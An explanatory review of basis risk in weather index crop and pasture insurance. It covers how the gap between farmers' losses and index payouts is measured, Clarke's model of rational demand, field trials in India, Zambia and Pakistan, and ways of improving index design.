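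Researchers also need to know what caused the loss. The Indian records don't give a cause, so the 51 percent includes crops lost to pests and disease. In terms of Angela's story, it measures production smoothing basis risk but isn't a definite measure of insured peril basis risk. Neglect can also look like a failure of the index. If a farmer takes a paid job and lets the rice fail, the data show a loss without a payout, as they would for a neighbour who worked hard and was unlucky.

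Finally, measuring the gap requires deciding which loss the insurance should cover. The Kenyan study compared payouts with animal deaths, a loss of assets, because the policy was meant to replace animals. For crop insurance, Morsink and colleagues prefer lost output. But some livestock policies pay early in a drought so that herders can buy fodder, and it is natural to compare those payouts with what the herders had to spend. Income is closer than output to what a family cares about, but it depends on prices. Prices move together across a region and carry over from one year to the next, so including them makes basis risk much harder to detect in a short record.

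### A rainfall index for American pasture

The United States has long weather records and satellite estimates of plant growth going back to the 1980s, so researchers there can avoid some of these obstacles. It also has a large rainfall insurance program for pasture. *Quantifying Basis Risk in Rainfall Index Insurance* (Belgacem and Parsons, 2025) reports that the program grew from 25 million insured acres in 2007 to nearly 290 million in 2023, with the government paying 51 to 59 percent of the premium.

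A rancher chooses a coverage level between 70 and 90 percent of normal rainfall and at least two separate two-month intervals. If rainfall in the rancher's grid square is below that level during a chosen interval, the policy pays for that interval.

Yu and Vandeveer (2017), in *Basis Risk and Effectiveness of Rainfall Index Insurance*, tested how well the index predicts forage on two university ranches. They left out one year at a time, fitted a formula to the other years and predicted the missing yield. With the programme's index, the typical error was about 90 percent as large as the error from guessing each plot's average yield. Using actual monthly rainfall lowered that only to 84 percent. Better rain measurement would have helped little, because rainfall alone was a weak predictor of grass growth. The estimate was preliminary and used just 105 observations, but the high miss rates in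 the later study of three ranches also point to a weak index.

Timing accounts for some of this. Drovers' *Timing Mismatch* explains that rain in one interval often feeds the grass that grows in the next. A rancher who insures the months when the grass is growing may fail to insure the earlier months when it needed the rain.

Later studies used satellites to cover far more land. Keller and Saitone (*Basis risk in the pasture, rangeland, and forage insurance program*, 2022) examined nearly 63 million acres in California. Feuz, Bosworth and colleagues (*Expanding on Basis Risk Estimates for Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage Insurance*, 2023) focused on the state's south-central coast, using 12 monitoring sites. Belgacem and Parsons compared the index with satellite-based estimates of forage in 176 Nebraska grid squares from 1988 to 2023. All three studies calculated how often the insurance failed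 to pay after a forage loss.

| Study | Both intervals failed to pay | Partial failures |
|---|---|---|
| Keller and Saitone, California | 14–25% | 31–46% (one interval failed) |
| Feuz and colleagues, California coast | 11% | 48% (at least one failed) |
| Belgacem and Parsons, Nebraska | 12% | 44% (exactly one failed) |

The last column mixes definitions. In Nebraska, at least one interval failed in 56 percent of losses (12 plus 44), which is higher than the coastal figure on the same definition. Other researchers have also quoted the California results differently. Belgacem and Parsons give 25 to 47 percent, and Benami and colleagues give up to 39 percent. They may have used different coverage levels, but readers could get quite different impressions of the programme depending on which figure they saw.

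Payments can also be too small. Keller and Saitone found that 36 percent of payments didn't cover the forage loss, with an average shortfall of $1.74 to $2.73 an acre, depending on the location and the value of the forage.

The Nebraska results include a real example of the problem with correlation. Insuring May–June with July–August gave an average correlation with forage of 0.450, and April–May with June–July gave 0.449. At 90 percent coverage, the first combination paid nothing in 6 percent of losses, compared with 12 percent for the second. But it also paid for only one interval in 53 percent of losses, compared with 33 percent. A rancher choosing by correlation would see no difference between them. (The exact figures depend on the averaging: elsewhere Belgacem and Parsons put complete misses for the first combination at 12 percent.)

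The two kinds of error don't always trade off. In the Arkansas research that Drovers describes, grid squares with many false positives also tended to have many false negatives. Ranchers in those squares could often receive money they didn't need and still get none after a loss.

An inaccurate index can still be good for the buyer if it errs in their favour and someone else pays. *Evaluating the Quality of Rainfall Index Insurance for California Pasture*, by Boucher, Saitone and Keeler, simulated a ranch with 300 cattle at a field station in California. The programme's index often overpaid and rarely missed a loss. The paper measured the insurance's value by the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed income a cautious rancher would find as attractive as the uncertain one. This was 3.10 without insurance, 3.12 with the programme and 3.17 with insurance against actual yield losses. With insurance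 based on a local rain gauge, it was 2.97, lower than with no insurance. The differences are small and come from one station, but they show why a miss rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a policy is worth buying.

### Giving shortfalls more weight

Maier and Scherer build the difference between shortfalls and overpayments into the measure itself. They define basis risk as a weighted squared error:

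basis risk = α² × (shortfall)² + (1 − α)² × (overpayment)²

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At one half, a shortfall and an overpayment of the same size count equally, and at two thirds the shortfall counts four times as much. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, since they are more likely to ruin a farmer or strain an insurer.

This definition determines the best payout. Suppose that, after a particular rainfall reading, a farmer is equally likely to have lost nothing or 4,000 rupees. If shortfalls and overpayments count equally, the best payout is the average loss, 2,000 rupees. If shortfalls count four times as much, it rises to 3,200. Statisticians call this number an expectile, a version of the average that moves towards the larger losses as the weight on shortfalls increases.

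The rule makes a value judgement explicit, which is useful when a donor and an insurer disagree about which errors matter most. But it can't make the index more informative, so the farmer who lost 4,000 rupees and the neighbour who lost nothing still receive the same 3,200. The average payout after that index reading is 60 percent higher than before, and premiums would have to cover the increase. An insurer also needs records of actual losses to calculate an expectile, and those are scarce.

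### Reporting the whole range of errors

Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, argues that no single number should be the main measure of basis risk. Insurers already describe catastrophe losses with a curve that gives the chance of exceeding each amount in a year. Assa proposes two similar curves for the mismatch between loss and payout, one for shortfalls and one for overpayments:

shortfall curve at x = P(loss − payout > x)

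overpayment curve at x = P(payout − loss > x)

A contract that falls 250 rupees short in four seasons out of five has the same average shortfall, 200 rupees a season, as one that falls 4,000 rupees short in one season out of twenty. But their shortfall curves would show the difference, because the chance of a shortfall above 1,000 rupees is zero for the first contract and 5 percent for the second. The far end of the curve also covers only seasons with large losses, since a contract can't fall 4,000 rupees short unless the farmer has lost at least that much.

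Insurers could estimate the shortfall that a contract is expected to exceed only once in 10, 20 or 50 years, and refuse to sell the contract if that shortfall is too high. For a scheme covering several regions, Assa wants them to report the worst regional shortfall as well as the total. Otherwise an overpayment in one region could cancel out a serious shortfall in another.

Assa tested the approach on simulated frost losses in three regions. The contracts had a maximum payout, but the losses had no upper limit. When Assa set the average payout equal to the average loss, buyers tended to come out ahead over shorter periods, while the large shortfalls appeared in rare, severe years. Assa treats this as a hypothesis for researchers to test on real contracts. That will be difficult with records as short as India's, because nine seasons are too few to measure a one-in-50-year shortfall directly.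 An insurer would have to estimate it with a model of how weather causes losses, and errors in that model would carry over into the curve.

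## When does an imperfect index leave the buyer worse off?

A farmer whose loss the index misses ends the season poorer than without insurance, but the contract may still be worth buying because it may pay in other seasons when the farmer badly needs the money. Whether it is worth buying depends on the price, how often the index misses a loss, and how much the farmer fears the worst season. That fear affects the case for index insurance very differently from the case for ordinary insurance.

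### Four possible outcomes

Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, works through the problem with a simple model. The farmer either loses a fixed amount or loses nothing, and the contract either pays or doesn't. Write p for the chance of a loss, q for the chance of a payout, and r for the chance that a loss occurs and the contract pays nothing. The probabilities of the four combinations are:

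| | No payout | Payout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 1 − q − r | q + r − p | 1 − p |
| Loss | r | p − r | p |
| Total | 1 − q | q | 1 |

The joint probability r is the share of all seasons in which a farmer suffers a loss and receives no payout. After a loss, the chance of receiving nothing is r/p, which is higher. The 51 percent miss rate for the Indian weather products corresponds to r/p, not r.

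Suppose p and q are both 1/3 and r is 1/9. In nine typical seasons, the farmer has three losses and the contract pays three times, but one of the losses brings no payout. The chance of receiving nothing after a loss is therefore 1/3. The farmer has wealth of 150, stands to lose 100 and buys full cover, which pays 100. The expected payout is 33.3, so the premium is 40 at a multiple of 1.2.

| Outcome | Seasons in nine | Wealth without insurance | Wealth with full cover |
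|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payout | 5 | 150 | 110 |
| Loss and payout | 2 | 50 | 110 |
| Loss, no payout | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Payout, no loss | 1 | 150 | 210 |

In seven seasons out of nine, the insured farmer ends up with 110 whether or not the crop fails. But the worst outcome falls from 50 to 10. Average wealth also falls, from 116.7 to 110, because the premium is higher than the expected payout. The variance is 2,222 with or without the insurance, so by that measure the full cover the farmer paid for has not reduced risk.

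Half cover works better. It lowers the variance by a quarter, the most any level of cover can achieve here, and the worst outcome is 30.

### Why the most cautious people buy the least

Someone who doesn't mind risk looks only at average wealth. This person would refuse the contract because it lowers the average.

An infinitely cautious person, who looks only at the worst outcome, would also refuse. Without insurance, the worst outcome is 50. Insuring a tenth of the loss costs 4 and lowers the worst outcome to 46, because the index may not pay after a loss. More cover lowers it further. Ordinary insurance pays after every loss, so full cover at the same premium would raise the worst outcome from 50 to 110, and the infinitely cautious person would buy it.

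Only people between these extremes buy index insurance at an unfair price. Economists often measure caution with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which describes how much the value of an extra unit of money rises as a person becomes poorer. Halving a person's wealth doubles that value at a coefficient of 1 and quadruples it at a coefficient of 2. Solving Clarke's model for the example gives the following results.

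| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Value of an extra unit after wealth halves | Best level of cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0% |
| 1 | 2 times | 18% |
| 2 | 4 times | 21% |
| 5 | 32 times | 11% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 6% |

Demand rises and then falls, and nobody with this kind of preference should insure more than about 22 percent of the loss. Clarke proves that demand follows the same pattern whenever the price is unfair, unless the contract is so poor that nobody should buy it.

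At a fair price, every risk-averse person should buy some cover as long as the index gives some information about losses, but nobody should buy full cover. If a subsidy pushes the price below the fair level, the insurance raises buyers' average income. This attracts the least cautious people most, while the most cautious still want very little cover.

Before Clarke's paper, economists were puzzled that few farmers bought rainfall insurance and that the most risk-averse seemed especially reluctant. Some thought farmers were confused about the product or lacked cash. In Clarke's model, both patterns can arise among farmers who understand the contract perfectly and can afford it.

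### When nobody should buy

Clarke also derives a condition under which no risk-averse person should buy any cover:

r ≥ p(1 − qm)

Here m is the premium multiple. Dividing by p and rearranging gives a version that is easier to interpret:

qm ≥ 1 − r/p

The left-hand side is the premium per unit of cover, and the right-hand side is the chance of a payout after a loss. If the premium is at least as large as that chance, then even in seasons with a loss the farmer pays in at least as much as the contract pays out on average, so the insurance fails to move money into the seasons when the farmer needs it.

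In the example, the chance of a payout after a loss is 2/3 and the premium is m/3 per unit of cover, so nobody should buy when the multiple m is 2 or more. With a perfect index, the limit would be 3. The catastrophic performance ratio compares the same two quantities. The Indian products scored 1.01 before subsidy, which put them almost exactly on the borderline.

A contract can pass this test and still be worth buying only in small amounts. Clarke calculates the most cover a buyer should sensibly take, assuming that people become more willing to accept a given gamble as they get richer. In the example, the limit is 75 percent of the loss at a fair price, about 36 percent at 1.2 times that price, and only 5 percent at 1.8 times.

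A government that judges the insurance by the number of people in poverty could reach a different conclusion. Suppose the poverty line is 100. Without insurance, the farmer is poor in three seasons out of nine. With full cover, the farmer is poor in only one, but then has 10 instead of 50. The expected poverty rate falls by two-thirds, but the worst poverty deepens. Clarke points out that a subsidy can succeed by this measure even if every rational buyer would have preferred the money in cash.

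### What the maize records imply

Clarke examined maize insurance on sale in 2009 in 31 subdistricts of a developing country, whose name is confidential, to see whether real contracts come close to the limit. Yield and weather data for 1999 to 2007 provided 261 observations, each pairing a subdistrict's average yield with the payout its contract would have made.

Nine years are too few to judge one contract, so Clarke pooled the data from all the contracts. He expressed each payout as a percentage of the contract's largest payout during the period, then sorted the yields into 20 groups from worst to best. Yields averaged 831 kilograms a hectare in the worst group and 5,381 in the best. The contract would have paid nothing in five of the worst group's 13 cases.

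The average payout was 29.7 percent of the maximum across all years and 52.0 percent in the group with the worst harvests, or 1.75 times as much. If the premium were more than 1.75 times the overall average payout, it would exceed the average payout even after the worst harvests, and no risk-averse farmer should buy the insurance.

Lower prices wouldn't have justified much cover either. Clarke calculated how much cover was best for farmers with different degrees of constant relative risk aversion. When the premium equalled the expected payout, the best amount was never more than 9.6 percent of the largest possible loss. That maximum fell to 2.7 percent when the premium was 1.25 times the expected payout, and to 0.9 percent at 1.5 times. Research that Clarke cites found premiums of 1.75 to 5.26 times the expected payout for seven unsubsidised Indian products. If those products tracked losses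 no better than the maize contracts did, farmers were right not to buy them.

The limit of 1.75 depends heavily on the 13 worst observations. If just one of the five missed payouts had been a full payment, the limit would have been about 2. The yields are also area averages, so they probably understate the basis risk that individual farmers face.

Some contracts do better. Ceballos (2017), in *Demand and Design Considerations for Smallholder Farmers’ Weather Index Insurance Products*, simulated rainfall around Canelones in Uruguay, where vegetable growers could insure against excess rain. The insurance would fail to pay in between one and five of every ten cases of critical crop loss, depending on the farm's location. Even for farms far from the rain gauge, the contract generally stayed within Clarke's limit. The simulation leaves out causes of basis risk other than differences in rainfall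 between farm and gauge.

### Price, distance and training in an Indian trial

If the theory is right, farmers should buy less insurance when the price or the basis risk is higher. Sales records alone aren't enough to test this, because farmers who live near a weather station may differ in other ways from those who live far away. *Demand for Weather Hedges in India* (Hill, Robles and Ceballos, 2013) uses a randomised trial among soybean farmers in Madhya Pradesh, in central India, to address this problem.

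An insurer offered rainfall contracts in 72 villages in 2011 and 2012. The researchers randomly assigned households discount vouchers of different sizes. They also installed three new weather stations in randomly chosen villages, and readings from these stations then determined insurance payouts in nearby villages. Those villages were 5 kilometres from their station on average, compared with 10 for villages that relied on an existing one. Sampled households in every village could attend two hours of training, and 37 randomly chosen villages received another two hours.

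Only 6.8 percent of households bought any insurance in the first year, and 4.0 percent in the second. The researchers had deliberately included many households with more land and schooling, which they expected to be the most likely to buy, so the share among ordinary farmers may have been even lower.

In the first year, a 10 percent price cut raised take-up by 1.3 percentage points, or about a fifth of its average level. Doubling the distance to the station lowered take-up by about 1.25 percentage points, but the evidence for this effect is weaker. When the researchers relied only on the random assignment of stations, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

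Discounts also raised demand more near a station. This fits the theory, because a lower price is worth little if the contract seldom pays when the buyer has a loss. The size of the difference is uncertain. In the revised analysis, Ceballos reports that households within 5 kilometres were almost ten times as sensitive to price as those more than 12 kilometres away, but the introduction to the same chapter says four times.

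The trial provides little support for the idea that demand rises and then falls with risk aversion. The researchers measured risk aversion by asking farmers to choose among hypothetical lotteries. Demand did rise and then fall as measured risk aversion increased, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With so few buyers, the trial could have missed a real pattern.

The extra training raised take-up by about 5 percentage points in the first year, a result of borderline statistical significance. The effect was gone by the second year. A test of insurance knowledge some months after the training showed no difference between farmers who attended two hours and those who attended four. Farmers who received larger discounts scored better, perhaps because the lower price gave them more reason to learn about the contract.

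Receiving an insurance payout made a household about 7 percentage points more likely to buy again, though only 14 households had received one. Buying insurance in 2011 didn't by itself increase that likelihood.

Hill and colleagues compared the cost of raising take-up by 10 percentage points in the first year. Discounts cost roughly $5 per person and training $20. Two new weather stations would have cost about $13 per household, but they would have lasted for years and improved the insurance as well as increasing sales.

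### Rain gauges on Zambian farms

Distance to the weather station is only a rough measure of basis risk. Kodama, Miura and Sakurai (2021), in *Basis Risk and Low Demand for Weather Index Insurance*, measured it more directly for 48 households in southern Zambia, using rain gauges that researchers had kept on their plots for five seasons. They estimated how often each plot would suffer a drought while the official station recorded too much rain for a payout. They defined drought as 280 millimetres of rain or less in January and February, when maize flowers.

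The researchers sold insurance at a fair price in three successive seasons and changed the contract each time, which let them compare what the same household bought under different levels of basis risk. The second column below shows the average r divided by the average p. The last column shows the best purchase under the researchers' formula, calculated from the same averages.

| Season and index | Chance of no payout in a drought | Share of expected loss insured | Best share according to the model |
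|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12: whole-season rain, distant station | 60% | 8.8% | 16% |
| 2012–13: January–February rain, distant station | 46% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 2013–14: November–December rain, nearer station | 72% | 4.3% | 0% |

The third contract had the nearest station and the highest miss rate. Farmers had asked for protection at planting time, so the index measured rain in November and December, while the researchers judged losses by rain in January and February. By their estimates, the contract would have paid in about 28 percent of droughts, although they had designed it to pay in a third of all seasons. For droughts during flowering, a lottery with the same odds would have done slightly better. (A farmer who lost seedlings in November might have judged it more kindly.)

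The yearly averages don't follow basis risk closely, partly because each unit of cover paid less after the first season. The effect appears when the researchers compare changes between households and account for how much maize each expected to lose in a drought. Cutting the probability of a drought without a payout by 5 percentage points would have raised purchases by 32 to 38 percent. The most risk-averse farmers also bought fewer units than moderately risk-averse ones, which fits Clarke's prediction that demand rises and then falls as risk aversion increases.

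Purchases were so small that increasing them by a third would have insured only another 1.7 to 2.8 percent of the expected loss. Kodama and colleagues conclude that reducing basis risk wouldn't be worth the expense. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they didn't measure the cost of a better index and they counted only the extra units bought, although a more accurate index also makes every existing unit more useful.

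Most households bought less than the model's recommended amount, so something besides basis risk reduced demand. Price is an unlikely reason, since the premium was fair and one unit cost about half a day's farm wage. The sample is small, and none of the three contracts paid out.

### What farmers in Punjab said they would pay

For *Demand for Crop Insurance*, a preliminary working paper, Baylis, Naeem and Zappalà (2025) described three yield contracts to farmers in 101 villages in Punjab, Pakistan. Each contract paid 30,000 Pakistani rupees an acre. One depended on the average yield of the district, another on the average yield of the subdistrict (tehsil), and the third on the farmer's own yield. Farmers went through a list of prices from zero to 1,200 rupees and said whether they would buy at each.

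About half would pay something for the insurance. Another 39 percent wanted it only if it was free, and a tenth refused it even then, mostly for reasons of religion or trust.

Farmers offered less for contracts whose index covered a larger area. The researchers estimate that moving from the tehsil to the district index lowered the average offer by 28 rupees, or roughly 10 percent. (In their abstract, they attribute the 10 percent to the larger step from the individual contract to the district one.) Farmers who said they understood insurance were more sensitive to the size of the area, so the average may understate how much an informed buyer dislikes basis risk.

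More risk-averse farmers offered more for the insurance, and Baylis and colleagues found no sign that offers fell among the most risk-averse. This conflicts with Clarke's prediction, but the offers were hypothetical, and the farmers' answers are hard to reconcile with one another. On average, farmers put the chance of a payout at 42 percent, which would make the contract worth over 12,000 rupees, yet they offered only about 280. Either they had little confidence in their own estimates or they were not weighing premiums against payouts as the model assumes.

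In all three studies, demand for index insurance is lower when basis risk is higher. Their results on the hump conflict, and no study has tested it with enough buyers at real prices to settle the question.

### Cash, trust and the choice of trigger

Premiums are usually due at planting time, when farmers also have to buy seed and fertiliser. Lichtenberg and Iglesias (2022), in *Index insurance and basis risk*, cite experiments in which more farmers bought insurance after being paid extra for taking part in a survey, or when they could pay the premium at harvest. So a farmer short of cash may turn down a contract worth buying. But in Zambia, farmers who had just won money in a game bought no more insurance than others, though most could afford the small premium anyway.

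Distrust of insurers is another obstacle. In the Indian trial's comparison villages, where nobody offered the new insurance, 93 percent of households trusted government insurance to pay, but only 19 percent trusted a private insurer to. Clarke's model can account for this distrust, because a farmer who suffers a loss and gets nothing is equally badly off whether the rain gauge missed the drought or the insurer refused to pay. Suppose the farmer in the invented example expects the insurer to default on one valid claim in five. The perceived chance of a payout after a loss then falls from 67 to 53 percent, and the highest multiple at which anyone should buy falls from 2 to 1.6.

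Lichtenberg and Iglesias think the contracts are part of the problem. In Clarke's model, the farmer chooses how much cover to buy but must accept the trigger. Lichtenberg and Iglesias let the farmer choose both, as some American and Spanish programmes do, and show that risk-averse farmers may prefer a trigger that pays only in severe conditions. The stricter trigger misses more losses but makes the insurance cheaper.

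In the invented example, full cover costs 66.7 at a multiple of 2, and nobody should buy it. Now suppose a stricter trigger pays in only one season out of nine, and always after a loss. The farmer receives nothing after two-thirds of losses, twice as often as before. But the premium for a payout of 100 falls to 22.2, and the chance of a payout after a loss is 33 percent, so some risk-averse people should now buy. The stricter trigger helps because it cuts payouts after losses by half but all payouts by two-thirds. If it cut both by the same proportion, the farmer would gain nothing.

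In *Index Insurance and Basis Risk*, a summary for general readers, Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez (2022) conclude that cost is a bigger obstacle than basis risk. In their simulations, farmers who could choose the trigger accepted more losses without a payout in return for lower premiums, and were much more likely to buy at commercial prices. But the simulated farmers had no shortage of cash, and the researchers call for field trials.

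Cost and basis risk are hard to separate. Clarke's condition includes both, and an index that misses many losses can still be worth buying if it is cheap enough. At a fair price, some cover is worthwhile for any risk-averse buyer if the contract is more likely to pay after a loss than at other times. But insurers must charge more than that to cover their expenses, and the more losses an index misses, the less they can charge before the cover stops being worth buying.

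### Buying more is not the same as benefiting

All these field studies measure what people bought or said they would buy. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance*, tried to measure whether people's decisions were good for them.

Participants in a laboratory experiment first chose among lotteries, which revealed how each person felt about risk, and then decided whether to buy index insurance. In the paper's example, someone starts with $20, may lose $15 and can buy insurance for $1.20. If the index matches the person's own outcome, the buyer ends with $18.80. If it doesn't, the buyer ends with $3.80 after a loss with no payout, or $33.80 after a payout with no loss.

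The researchers used each person's lottery choices to calculate the certainty equivalent with and without insurance. The benefit of buying is the amount by which insurance raises the certainty equivalent. A person can lose out by buying when this benefit is negative, or by refusing when it is positive.

A buyer of index insurance has to combine two risks, that the index will show a loss and that it won't match the buyer's own experience. Economists call this a compound risk. If the index has a 10 percent chance of showing a loss and an 80 percent chance of matching, the chance that the buyer has a loss but the index doesn't show one is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent. Few people would calculate this before buying. To isolate the effect of having to combine the risks, the experiment also included insurance with the same final odds stated as a single risk.

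Participants made worse decisions when they faced the compound risk. Harrison and colleagues also found that take-up was an unreliable guide to benefit, and that different factors increased purchases and welfare. A laboratory experiment with small sums can't reproduce the fear of losing a harvest, but the finding affects how to interpret the field trials. The extra training in Madhya Pradesh increased insurance purchases for a year, but nobody can tell whether it left the buyers better off without knowing how they felt about risk and how well the index tracked their own fields.

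## How much can a better index narrow the gap?

An insurer can make an index more accurate by improving the weather data, choosing a measure closer to what the crop needs, fitting the payout formula more carefully, or measuring the harvest itself. Researchers have mostly tested these changes by calculating what a contract would have paid in past years. The results are most convincing when the contract was designed without data from the years or places used to test it.

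### Estimating the rain at the farm

The simplest contract uses the nearest weather station. Guo and Li compared this with several methods of interpolation, which combine readings from different stations. They used daily rainfall from 138 stations in the central United States between 1990 and 1993. To test each method, they hid a tenth of the stations at a time and estimated their rainfall from the rest.

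Estimating rainfall from the nearest station gave a typical error of 5.76 millimetres a day. Averaging up to 20 nearby stations, with more weight on the closest ones, reduced this to 4.71. Kriging, which uses the data to estimate how quickly the similarity between stations fades with distance, did slightly worse than this weighted average. It did better only when Guo and Li first took the cube root of the rainfall to make the wettest days less extreme, which lowered the error to 4.64. Most of the extra gain came on days without extreme rain.

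Interpolation can also make an index worse. Some contracts pay according to the longest dry spell of the year. Estimating its length from the nearest station gave an error of about 5.9 days, and averaging the dry spells recorded at several stations cut the error to about 5. But when Guo and Li interpolated each day's rainfall and then counted days with less than 1 millimetre as dry, the error rose to between 8.2 and 9.4 days. Suppose four equally distant stations record 0, 0, 0 and 8 millimetres. The estimate for the farm is 2 millimetres, so the day no longer counts as dry, and one such day can split a long dry spell in two.

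These tests compare estimated rain with actual rain, so they don't show how much closer the payouts would come to farmers' losses. Interpolation also requires data from weather stations. In *Weather index‐based insurances for farmers in the North China Plain*, Erec Heimfarth and Musshoff (2011) concluded that a rainfall contract could serve the area around a station up to the level of a community, but they had few stations and no data from individual farms.

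### Matching the index to the crop

Bucheli, Dalhaus and Finger (2020), in *The optimal drought index for designing weather index insurance*, tested how much the choice of drought index matters on 85 wheat farms in eastern Germany. They first adjusted the dates of coverage to match the wheat's growth, because drought does the most damage from when the stems begin to lengthen until the grain starts to ripen. Germany's weather service collects the dates of these stages from about 1,200 observers, so the researchers could set a separate window for each farm and year. The average window ran from 27 April to 3 July, but its length varied from 20 to 113 days, so a contract with fixed dates would often have covered the wrong weeks. All their contracts used the adjusted windows, so the results don't show how much the timing contributed. Where there are no such observers, insurers could adjust the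 dates using satellite images of vegetation, as Gao, Yang and Liu (2024) mention in *Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance*.

Bucheli and colleagues then compared five drought indices. They set each farm's trigger and payout per missing unit of the index using its own past harvests, usually about 16. They charged a fair premium and calculated how much the contract reduced the cost of risk, which is the average income a moderately cautious farmer would give up to remove all uncertainty.

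| Drought index | Average reduction in the cost of risk | Farms for which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Total rainfall | 7.3% | 6 |
| Rainfall compared with the local norm | 8.1% | 11 |
| Rainfall minus potential evaporation, compared with the local norm | 6.3% | 8 |
| Soil moisture | 7.9% | 13 |
| Evaporative stress | 13.4% | 30 |
| Best index for each farm | 16.9% | – |

The evaporative stress index compares the water that soil and plants release with the amount they would release if water were unlimited. It did best on average even though its data were cruder. The rainfall figures came from about 5,000 stations, while the evaporation figures came from a model that used 280 stations and assumed grass growing on sandy loam. For these farms, measuring something close to the plant's needs mattered more than measuring rain precisely.

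Sixteen farms gained nothing from any of the indices. Across all the farms, the best index for each was worth an average of €5.96 a hectare, against a fair premium of about €32. A markup of more than about 18 percent on the fair premium would erase the average farm's benefit, although some farms would still benefit from the insurance at a higher markup.

Choosing an index for each farm added only €1 a hectare to what the evaporative stress index achieved alone, and some of that gain may not be real. Picking the index that worked best in each farm's past can't give a worse result over that same period than using one index for every farm. The two rainfall indices use the same readings, so a few unusual seasons could decide which of them performs better.

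Bucheli and colleagues checked for this problem by leaving out one farm at a time, fitting the payout formula to the others and applying it to the farm left out. The main results held. Some farms did better with a formula based on similar farms than with their own, which suggests that 16 harvests are too few to fit a formula reliably. But the farms shared the same droughts, and each farm's best index still seems to have been chosen using that farm's own results. A harder test would have been to choose the index using the early years and check it on later ones.

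### Fitting the payout to bad years

Ordinary regression estimates the average harvest at each level of the index, which can be the wrong target for insurance. Suppose a missing millimetre of rain reduces the wheat harvest by 5 kilograms in a field that is otherwise doing well, but by 12 kilograms in a field already suffering from heat. A formula based on the average would pay for between 5 and 12 kilograms per missing millimetre, which is too little for the farmer who is worse off.

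Bucheli and colleagues therefore used quantile regression, which can fit a line to the lower harvests. Their version multiplied each harvest's distance from the line by 0.3 if it was above the line and by 0.7 if below, then chose the line with the smallest total. Because harvests below the line count for more, the chosen line is low enough that only about 30 percent of harvests fall beneath it. Its slope sets the payout for each unit by which the index falls short.

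This method reduced risk more than ordinary regression did, and the main results also held when the researchers targeted the lowest 20 percent of harvests. But it is harder to fit to a short record, because with 16 harvests only about five lie below the line.

### How a useless index can look good

Suppose an insurer has 20 years of yields and can choose among five weather variables, five starting dates and four window lengths, which makes 100 candidate indices. Even if none of them has any connection with the harvest, each will show some correlation with yields by chance, and the insurer will notice the strongest.

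If the 100 candidates are independent of one another, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.58, positive or negative, enough to "explain" a third of the variation in yields. With only ten years of data, it will be about 0.79, enough to "explain" more than 60 percent. In future years the chosen index will explain nothing. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means the formula matches accidents in the data that won't happen again. Real candidates overlap, since rain in June resembles rain in June and July, so 100 of them offer fewer than 100 independent chances of an accidental match. But most insurers also adjust the trigger and the payout, which adds more chances.

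Designers usually guard against overfitting by fitting the index to some of the years and testing it on the others. This works poorly for rare disasters, because a few test years may not include one. Columbia University's school of public policy (Columbia SIPA, 2026) argues that insurers should check an index's performance in bad years as a basic screening step before deploying it, rather than discover it after expanding.

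Designers can also limit how closely the formula follows the data. *Monopoly Pricing of Weather Index Insurance* (Boonen, Li and Quan, 2025) describes earlier work that penalised complicated payout curves or condensed many weather variables into a few before fitting. Pooling similar farms also helps, as in Germany.

Another approach is to predict the missing losses with a model, then fit the contract to the recorded and predicted losses together, as *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (2025) proposes. This gave better estimates of the best contract even when half the loss data were missing. But the predictions can only fill gaps in an existing record, and any mistakes in them affect the contract.

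### What satellites add

Satellite images of vegetation can reveal damage from causes other than a lack of rain, but how much they help depends on what the insurer would otherwise use. Gao and colleagues cite a German study by Möllmann and others that tested three satellite measures of plant health. Contracts based on one of them, the vegetation health index, had significantly lower basis risk, especially where weather stations were sparse.

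A simple greenness index works less well for some crops than for pasture, and Stigler and Lobell found it no better than a rainfall index for Kenyan maize. A green field can still produce little grain, whereas livestock eat the greenery itself.

Satellites also detect some dangers better than others. In Zambia, IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, found that satellite-based weather indices were about twice as effective at measuring drought as at measuring excess rain. The weather insurance available there would cover only about 30 percent of the risks that farmers reported from past years.

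### Payouts from a neural network

Most index contracts use a few weather variables and a payout that rises in a straight line, but crops respond to weather in more complicated ways. For example, heat may do little harm after a wet spring but ruin a crop after a dry one. A neural network can fit relationships like this by passing the weather data through layers of simple calculations and adjusting those calculations to improve the results.

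In *Managing Weather Risk with a Neural Network-Based Index Insurance*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to design insurance for maize in Illinois. The network calculated a payout from six weather measures for each month of the year, or 72 numbers. They trained it to make a cautious farmer as well off as possible after paying the premium, rather than to predict yields, so a missed disaster counted for more than a small error in a good year.

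The network had thousands of adjustable numbers, so it needed far more than 20 harvests. Chen and colleagues removed the long-term rise in yields and combined data from 84 counties between 1925 and 2018, which gave them 7,869 observations. They trained the network on the earliest 70 percent of the data, used the next 15 percent to choose its size, and kept the most recent 15 percent for the final test. They stopped the training early to limit overfitting. The table shows how several contracts performed in the test years. The third column is the reduction in the standard deviation of the farmer's wealth, and the last is the increase in the certainty equivalent.

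| Payout formula | Weather variables | Reduction in the spread of wealth | Benefit per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 4.8% | $0.69 |
| Straight line | 5 | 10.0% | $3.91 |
| Cubic curve | 5 | 11.7% | $4.90 |
| Neural network | 5 | 20.3% | $11.94 |
| Straight line | 72 | 24.8% | $12.61 |
| Neural network | 72 | 39.8% | $19.36 |

Much of the improvement came from using more variables. A linear formula with all 72 variables did better than a neural network with five. The comparison may be unfair to the simpler five-variable contracts, because Chen and colleagues chose the five variables that mattered most to the network, none of which was among the five most strongly correlated with payouts.

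Three of the network's five most important variables describe the weather in November and December, outside the growing season. Chen and colleagues suggest that winter moisture stays in the soil and helps the next crop. That explanation holds only if the network paired each harvest with the winter before it. But the weather and yield records both start in 1925, which suggests that the network used November and December of the year of the harvest, when most of the maize was already out of the field. In that case the weather in those months couldn't have caused the losses, though it might still be related to the weather that did.

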